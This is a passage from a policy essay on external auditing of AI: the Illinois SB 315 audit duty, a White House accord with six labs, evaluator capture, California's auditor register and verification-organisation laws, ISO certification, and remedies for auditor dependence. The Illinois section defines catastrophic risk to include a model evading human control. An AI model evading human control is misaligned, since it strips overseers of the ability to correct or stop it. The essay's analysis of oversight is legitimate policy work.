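Requiring companies to reply to their evaluators would help close this gap. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform has a month to explain what it will do about each of its auditor's recommendations or why it refuses. Frontier AI companies generally face no such requirement when outsiders evaluate their models. Casper and colleagues compared these evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up.

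### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike the earlier frontier AI safety laws in California and New York, SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an outside audit every year.

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that meet two conditions:

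- They have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- Together with their affiliates, they had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading human control.

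The audit duty starts on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has met its risk management and disclosure duties. It chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a commissioned audit, although the law calls it independent. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

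The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

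Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it redacted and why. This requirement is stricter than the arrangement in METR's pilot.

The company also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law exempts any unredacted report these officials hold from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. But the law doesn't require the company to provide one. If a company redacted too much, officials might have no more evidence of it than the public does.

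The law also lets the company set the most important thresholds. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that succeeds in more than half of its cyberattack tests. If the company releases a model that succeeds in 60% of them without those safeguards, the auditor must report the breach. If the model succeeds in 45%, the auditor can truthfully report that the company complied, even if 45% is already dangerous. Auditors of online platforms in the EU face the same problem when platforms set their own benchmarks.

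One argument for starting this way is that there is no agreed safe limit for most of these abilities, and a legislature that set one in 2026 might soon have to change it. Companies must also publish their frameworks, so critics can object to very weak ones. But the law requires the auditor only to check compliance, not to judge whether the framework is adequate.

Only the attorney general can sue under the law, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and breaking the company's own framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost, so a large company might fear the publicity more than the fine.

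Developers could eventually choose to follow a federal law or guidance document instead of part of this system, if Illinois designates it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules would have to include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to have "robust internal controls", an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

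Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start.

The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. They agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other deadlines:

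| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team; hire an external auditor; announce a timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The dated commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and receiving the first report years later. None of them requires the company to publish the findings, whereas Illinois will require at least a redacted report.

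The auditors will also start up to a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor may at first have no criterion to apply. The gap could be useful if the company lets the auditor criticise the draft standards. But an auditor who helps to write the standards will later have to judge a system they partly designed, which the EU forbids for auditors of online platforms.

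In August 2026 the White House said it would not publicly release its own framework for vetting frontier models before they launch (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Only a select group of companies would know the details. Secrecy might stop other developers from preparing for the tests, but the government most wants to vet models from the companies in that group. Without the details, outsiders can't judge whether passing the tests means much.

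The accord could still achieve something, because it commits six companies to outside audits about a year before the Illinois requirement begins and sends the results to board members, who can overrule executives. Two weeks before the signing, Henry Papadatos, director of the non-profit SaferAI, had made the basic objection to voluntary measures, saying that what companies were doing was good but "only based on their goodwill" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

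### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for stronger measures than those in the accord. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier call by Anthropic for binding audits of frontier models. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the companies and require risk assessments and outside testing.

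An embedded evaluator could watch managers make a decision instead of reconstructing it from their records. This matters most for models a company uses internally, because there may be no launch to prompt an outside test. METR's pilot covered one month, and a company could have changed its monitoring the following week. Brundage and colleagues' third level of assurance similarly requires auditors to stay for years and review major training runs and releases as they happen.

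The main danger is capture, in which evaluators come to share the interests of the company they are checking. Someone who works beside the same engineers for years may begin to trust them too much, or may hope to join them. Evaluators who aren't embedded can also be captured. METR acknowledged that it let companies leave silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relationships with them. A reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

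Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before joining a company they have audited or auditing a company they have worked for. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. For an AAL-3 audit, someone other than the company would have to pay, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the auditors' work.

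With these protections, embedding evaluators seems worth the risk, because an outsider who knows little is also easy to mislead. A company can influence that outsider just by choosing which documents to send. But embedded evaluators need the protections along with the access. If a company can dismiss them whenever it likes, they will be in much the same position as the internal auditors at Google, but with less job security.

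### Money and personal ties

Some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, according to Curi. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a strong interest in the dangers of AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

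METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluate their models.

These replies answer some of the criticism. A board seat that did not yet exist could not have influenced an investigator, unless the appointment was already under discussion. Expertise is a good reason to hire former employees, but not to let them assess their former colleagues' work immediately. An evaluator could hire them and set a waiting period for such assessments. Sympathy with effective altruism is a different problem, because it would more plausibly make an evaluator too alarmed about a model than too lenient. A company that distrusted such an evaluator could ask for a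 second one with different views, as long as both published their methods.

Evaluators that refuse the companies' money can still face financial pressure. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for much of the outside work, and that this funding is more concentrated than chance would explain. If one large donor withdrew, several evaluators might have to shrink at the same time. The study covers only funding that organisations disclose.

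*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic connected with the campaign group ControlAI, rejects the whole approach. It argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, and that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies. If outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, a company can keep releasing models as long as the outsiders fail, even if they fail because they had only three weeks and the same access as an ordinary customer.

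That objection applies to many evaluations today, but an audit can require the company to show that its system is safe. Under Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance, the company gives the auditors a "safety case", a structured argument for this claim with supporting evidence, and the auditors verify most or all of it. If the evidence is missing, the auditors can report that the company has not proved its claim, without having to find the danger themselves. The company's own framework or the law determines whether it must then delay the release, and the Illinois law does not give auditors the power to stop a release.

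## Who may work as an AI auditor: standards, qualifications and registers

In most places anyone can offer to audit a large company's AI, although auditing its books usually requires an accounting licence. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023 but keeps no list of approved auditors. Illinois's frontier AI law and the White House accord will soon create more work for auditors. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that begin to regulate AI auditors, as Fox-Sowell reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

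One of the laws, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and will bar unregistered people from doing certain audits. The other, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors with expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

Neither law requires a company to have its AI audited. Several California bills had proposed such a requirement, but the state had enacted none of them by July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators were then considering two more bills, which would require yearly audits of companion chatbots.

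### A register without an exam

AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered AI audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with California law. The agency must open the register by the same date.

California already requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A consultant hired to check a company's protocol would be doing a covered audit and would have to register. If the company instead hired the consultant to measure how often the chatbot gets historical dates wrong, the consultant probably would not have to register, because the result wouldn't affect compliance with any state law. Researchers who test the chatbot as ordinary users also seem to be exempt,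 since they don't examine the company's internal controls.

To register, auditors pay a yearly fee and supply:

- their contact details and a description of their services in at most 500 words;
- the California laws under which they conduct audits;
- any relevant certifications they hold;
- their standard procedure, including the standards they apply and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate.

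The agency must publish this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors don't have to pass an exam or show any experience, so customers can read a firm's description of its work on the register but can't learn how good the work is. The law does require auditors to assign competent people to each audit and to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. The agency may also make the requirements stricter by adopting further professional standards.

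The auditor must give the client a signed report that sets out the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for any faults, and the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access. Under such a rule, an auditor who tested a hiring tool with random numbers, as some did in New York, would have to tell the client that the evidence was weak. But the law does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

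Auditors may accept a reasonable fee from the company they audit, but they may not judge their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for the audit's subject while working for the client in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not look for a job with the client until they have finished. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking such a job. The final law lets them apply the day after they finish, so anyone hoping to work for the client has a reason to please it during the audit.

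Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of those in AB 1405. This exemption could cover much of the market, since large accounting firms already do most audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Accountants have long experience of weighing evidence, and their code requires them to be competent in the work they accept, but knowing how to check a company's controls does not by itself equip someone to test a language model.

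The California Board of Accountancy warned in 2025 that the bill would create overlapping oversight and inconsistencies in who performs audits and how, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The final law reduces the overlap by sending complaints about accountants to the Board when the agency finds a violation, but two auditors who do the same job may now follow different rules.

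### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 is more demanding than the register, but voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs and on what grounds it may suspend them. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess an AI system's risks, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of their clients.

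| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the status | Anyone who offers a covered AI audit | Nobody |
| Date | Register and ban by 1 January 2029 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Test of expertise | None before registration | The agency considers expertise, staff and methods |
| Payment by the client | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not tied to the result |
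| Regular reporting to the state | Updates to the registration details | Yearly report on methods and on changes in funding or governance |

An IVO's yearly report does not have to include what its audits found. The state could therefore learn that an IVO had changed its test for cyberattack risk without learning which models had failed.

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes IVOs as a market-based approach and links them to the work of Gillian Hadfield, a leading proponent of "regulatory markets". Fathom sponsored SB 813. The bill's supporters told the Assembly committee that the state would set desired outcomes, such as safety and privacy, and private experts would check whether AI systems achieved them.

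The final law gives the state a much smaller role in setting standards than an earlier version, which would have created a commission to write minimum standards for compliance and more ambitious safety standards. Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards on 24 August, about two weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will now help to identify standards. The agency may therefore have to judge applicants' ability to assess AI before there is agreement on how to do it well.

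### Is it too early to choose auditors?

Supporters of the laws argue that the lack of recognised auditors is itself a danger. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was acting because the federal government was unable or unwilling to.

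The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, opposed both bills. In an August statement, BSA (2026) said the bills "put the cart before the horse" because the infrastructure for AI audits did not yet exist. In a letter to McNerney later that month, BSA (2026) objected that SB 813 did not require IVOs to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. Customers and courts might still trust a state designation.

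BSA also thought voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit that followed an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so companies might buy audits to protect themselves. BSA complained that the bill did not explain how a standard becomes an identified one, and asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish fault. Under the final law, failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability, but there is no similar protection for companies that skip the audit.

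Most of these criticisms of SB 813 are fair, but they support stricter criteria at least as well as they support waiting. In an August 2025 letter, BSA (2025) opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because AI auditing lacked a framework for auditors' professional conduct, yet a year later it opposed the laws that would start to build one. BSA prefers that companies write impact assessments and run risk management programmes, which its members could do without an outside auditor. Amsterdam's welfare model had impact assessments too, but only later tests on applicants showed how it treated different groups.

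BSA's preference for international standards is easier to defend. TechNet, another trade association, pointed out that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes, so an auditor approved in one state might have to qualify again in another. A federal licence could avoid this. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, described in the Assembly committee's analysis, would have a federal centre license IVOs and require large frontier AI developers to hire one to check their compliance twice a year.

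A bill introduced in Virginia in January would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs, with help from an advisory board (VPAP, 2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead directs the commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible. The commission must consider how large the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, which standards already exist and what the scheme would cost. It must examine licensing only if it recommends a scheme.

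The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, says legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, but the commission is free to recommend against one. Virginia's choice to study the question before licensing auditors makes sense because a licence is hard to design until someone knows what auditors can measure. The drawback is that companies will hire auditors in the meantime, because the White House accord requires them to do so by the end of 2026.

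### Certifying organisations and their certifiers

International standards already provide part of the system BSA wants. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation must assess risks and possible effects on people, audit itself and correct any faults. An outside certifier checks its documents, interviews staff and samples its records before issuing a certificate.

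The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so it does not show how well any model performs. In the Microsoft example, the fictional speech-recognition team's product missed its fairness targets, but the team's employer could still hold a valid certificate if the team had assessed the risk, documented the gap and planned further tests. A customer who wants to know whether the product works for older dialect speakers needs the test results.

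ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors must know, to the general ISO rules for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditation body can check a certifier against it. The standard meets BSA's demand for recognised qualifications better than California's register does, but only for audits of management systems. A certifier may meet ISO/IEC 42006 and still have no special skill in measuring bias or eliciting dangerous abilities from a model.

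Auditors have also begun to organise themselves. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors issued its Seville Declaration in 2025, but a private association can discipline only its members, and auditors can sell audits without joining. According to the auditing firm BABL AI, its head, Shea Brown, testified for AB 1405 in 2025 and also represented the association. Auditors know the work well, but established firms also stand to gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors.

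In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the British government plans to start less formally, by bringing together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a description of the skills auditors need. A code of ethics is quick to write, but Mittelstadt's evidence from other professions suggests that it will have little effect unless somebody enforces it.

### Do auditors share a method?

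An examiner can fail a bad auditor only if there is some agreement on what a good audit is. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards. It also called for formal evaluation of auditors and "potentially" accreditation.

The field has grown since then, but much of its literature still describes audits that nobody has carried out. A scoping review from August 2026 found that over 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals. Auditors therefore have many suggested procedures to choose from but little evidence of which ones find the most faults.

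There are also technical obstacles. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. It adds that people disagree about which risks matter most and that customers' uses of a system are hard to predict.

Some parts of an audit are more settled, such as calculating a selection rate, which an examiner can mark right or wrong. Yet many auditors in New York did not follow even the city's definition of the impact ratio. A basic exam might have prevented many of those errors. It would have helped much less with judging online platforms' systemic risks, which auditors had to do without settled benchmarks.

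A general licence to audit AI would therefore overstate what its holder can do. It would be more useful to license people for particular tasks, such as testing hiring tools for bias or checking a company's security, and to add tasks as the methods for them mature. AB 1405 is a small step in this direction because it makes auditors list the laws they work under, though it doesn't make them prove that they understand those laws.

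### When the client narrows the question

Even competent auditors can mislead the public if the client chooses a convenient question. Pymetrics had job applicants play computer games and compared their results with those of an employer's successful employees. In 2020 the company paid researchers at Northeastern University to check whether its software met the four-fifths rule, as it claimed, and whether its own staff could get around the safeguards. The researchers examined the source code and found that the software did what the company said.

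The researchers did not test whether the games picked people who would do the job well. A program that selected applicants at random would usually meet the four-fifths rule too, at least with large groups, so an employer could not infer from the audit that the games were worth using. The narrow question did allow the researchers to reach a clear answer. The problem was that pymetrics advertised the result as a "third-party audit", which many readers would take as broader approval.

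HireVue, which sold software that assessed recorded job interviews, hired ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consulting firm. In January 2021 HireVue published ORCAA's conclusion that the software's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the full report, objected that it covered only one use of the software. The audit had not examined HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces, the feature that had drawn much of the criticism. HireVue announced around the same time that it had dropped that feature.

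AB 1405 would address half of this problem in the audits it covers. The auditor would have to state the scope and list anything within that scope that the audit left out. But the report would go to the client, which could still quote the most favorable sentence in an advertisement. A simple further rule would require any company that advertises an audit to publish the whole report, apart from narrow redactions for security and trade secrets.

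### Four remedies for the auditor's dependence

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a negative report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $500,000 on average (0.5 × 5 × $200,000). If an undeservedly positive report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed $10 million to outweigh that loss, because 5% of $10 million is $500,000.

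These invented figures show how several proposed remedies would change the incentive:

| Rule | Average cost of a negative report to the auditor | Penalty needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Rotation leaves only one more year with the client | $100,000 | $2 million |
| A public body assigns and pays the auditor | $0 | None |
| Inspectors recheck audits, raising the chance of exposure to 25% | $500,000 | $2 million |

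The calculation leaves out professional pride and reputation. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. The case shows that a bad audit can destroy an auditor, but that danger did not deter Andersen, which was one of the world's largest accounting firms.

**Rotation** limits how much future income an auditor has at stake with one client. AB 1405 sets no maximum term, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act. But a maximum term does not stop a client from leaving early, as X did after FTI's critical audit. Auditors therefore also need a fixed term that the client cannot shorten without a good reason. Rotation requires enough qualified firms, and each new auditor needs time to learn how the company works.

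**Pooled fees** address the dependence more directly. Each company pays into a fund, and someone else uses it to hire auditors. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments consider public or pooled funding for evaluators of advanced AI, as well as a licensing system. If the companies controlled the fund, they could still favour lenient auditors, so a public body would need to assign the work. That body would need its own technical staff, or it might assign the wrong auditor. Even with pooled fees, a company can still limit what an auditor sees.

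Liability would make auditors pay for careless work, but neither California law gives injured people a new right to sue an auditor. The risk of large damages could also lead auditors to decline to judge hard questions or to write conclusions too narrow to be wrong. Insurance costs could drive small specialist firms out of the market and leave it to the big accounting firms.

Reducing the audited company's liability is riskier still. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified AI an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can defeat a claim, against some lawsuits. Developers would then have had a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law avoids most of this danger by letting a court consider an audit, including how good it was, without treating it as decisive.

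Accreditation can remove incompetent auditors, but the accreditor has to inspect finished audits as well as application forms, or it will miss auditors who describe good methods and then do poor work. AB 1405 makes such inspections possible by requiring auditors to keep their reports and supporting evidence for ten years, but it does not require routine inspections. The agency can investigate a registered auditor after someone reports a violation, and it can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

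The client is well placed to report a lenient auditor because it has the report, but it is probably happy with the result and may have little reason to complain. The people the AI system affects may never see the report. That leaves the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report misconduct. If the agency also rechecked a few audits at random each year, it could find bad work without waiting for an employee to report it.
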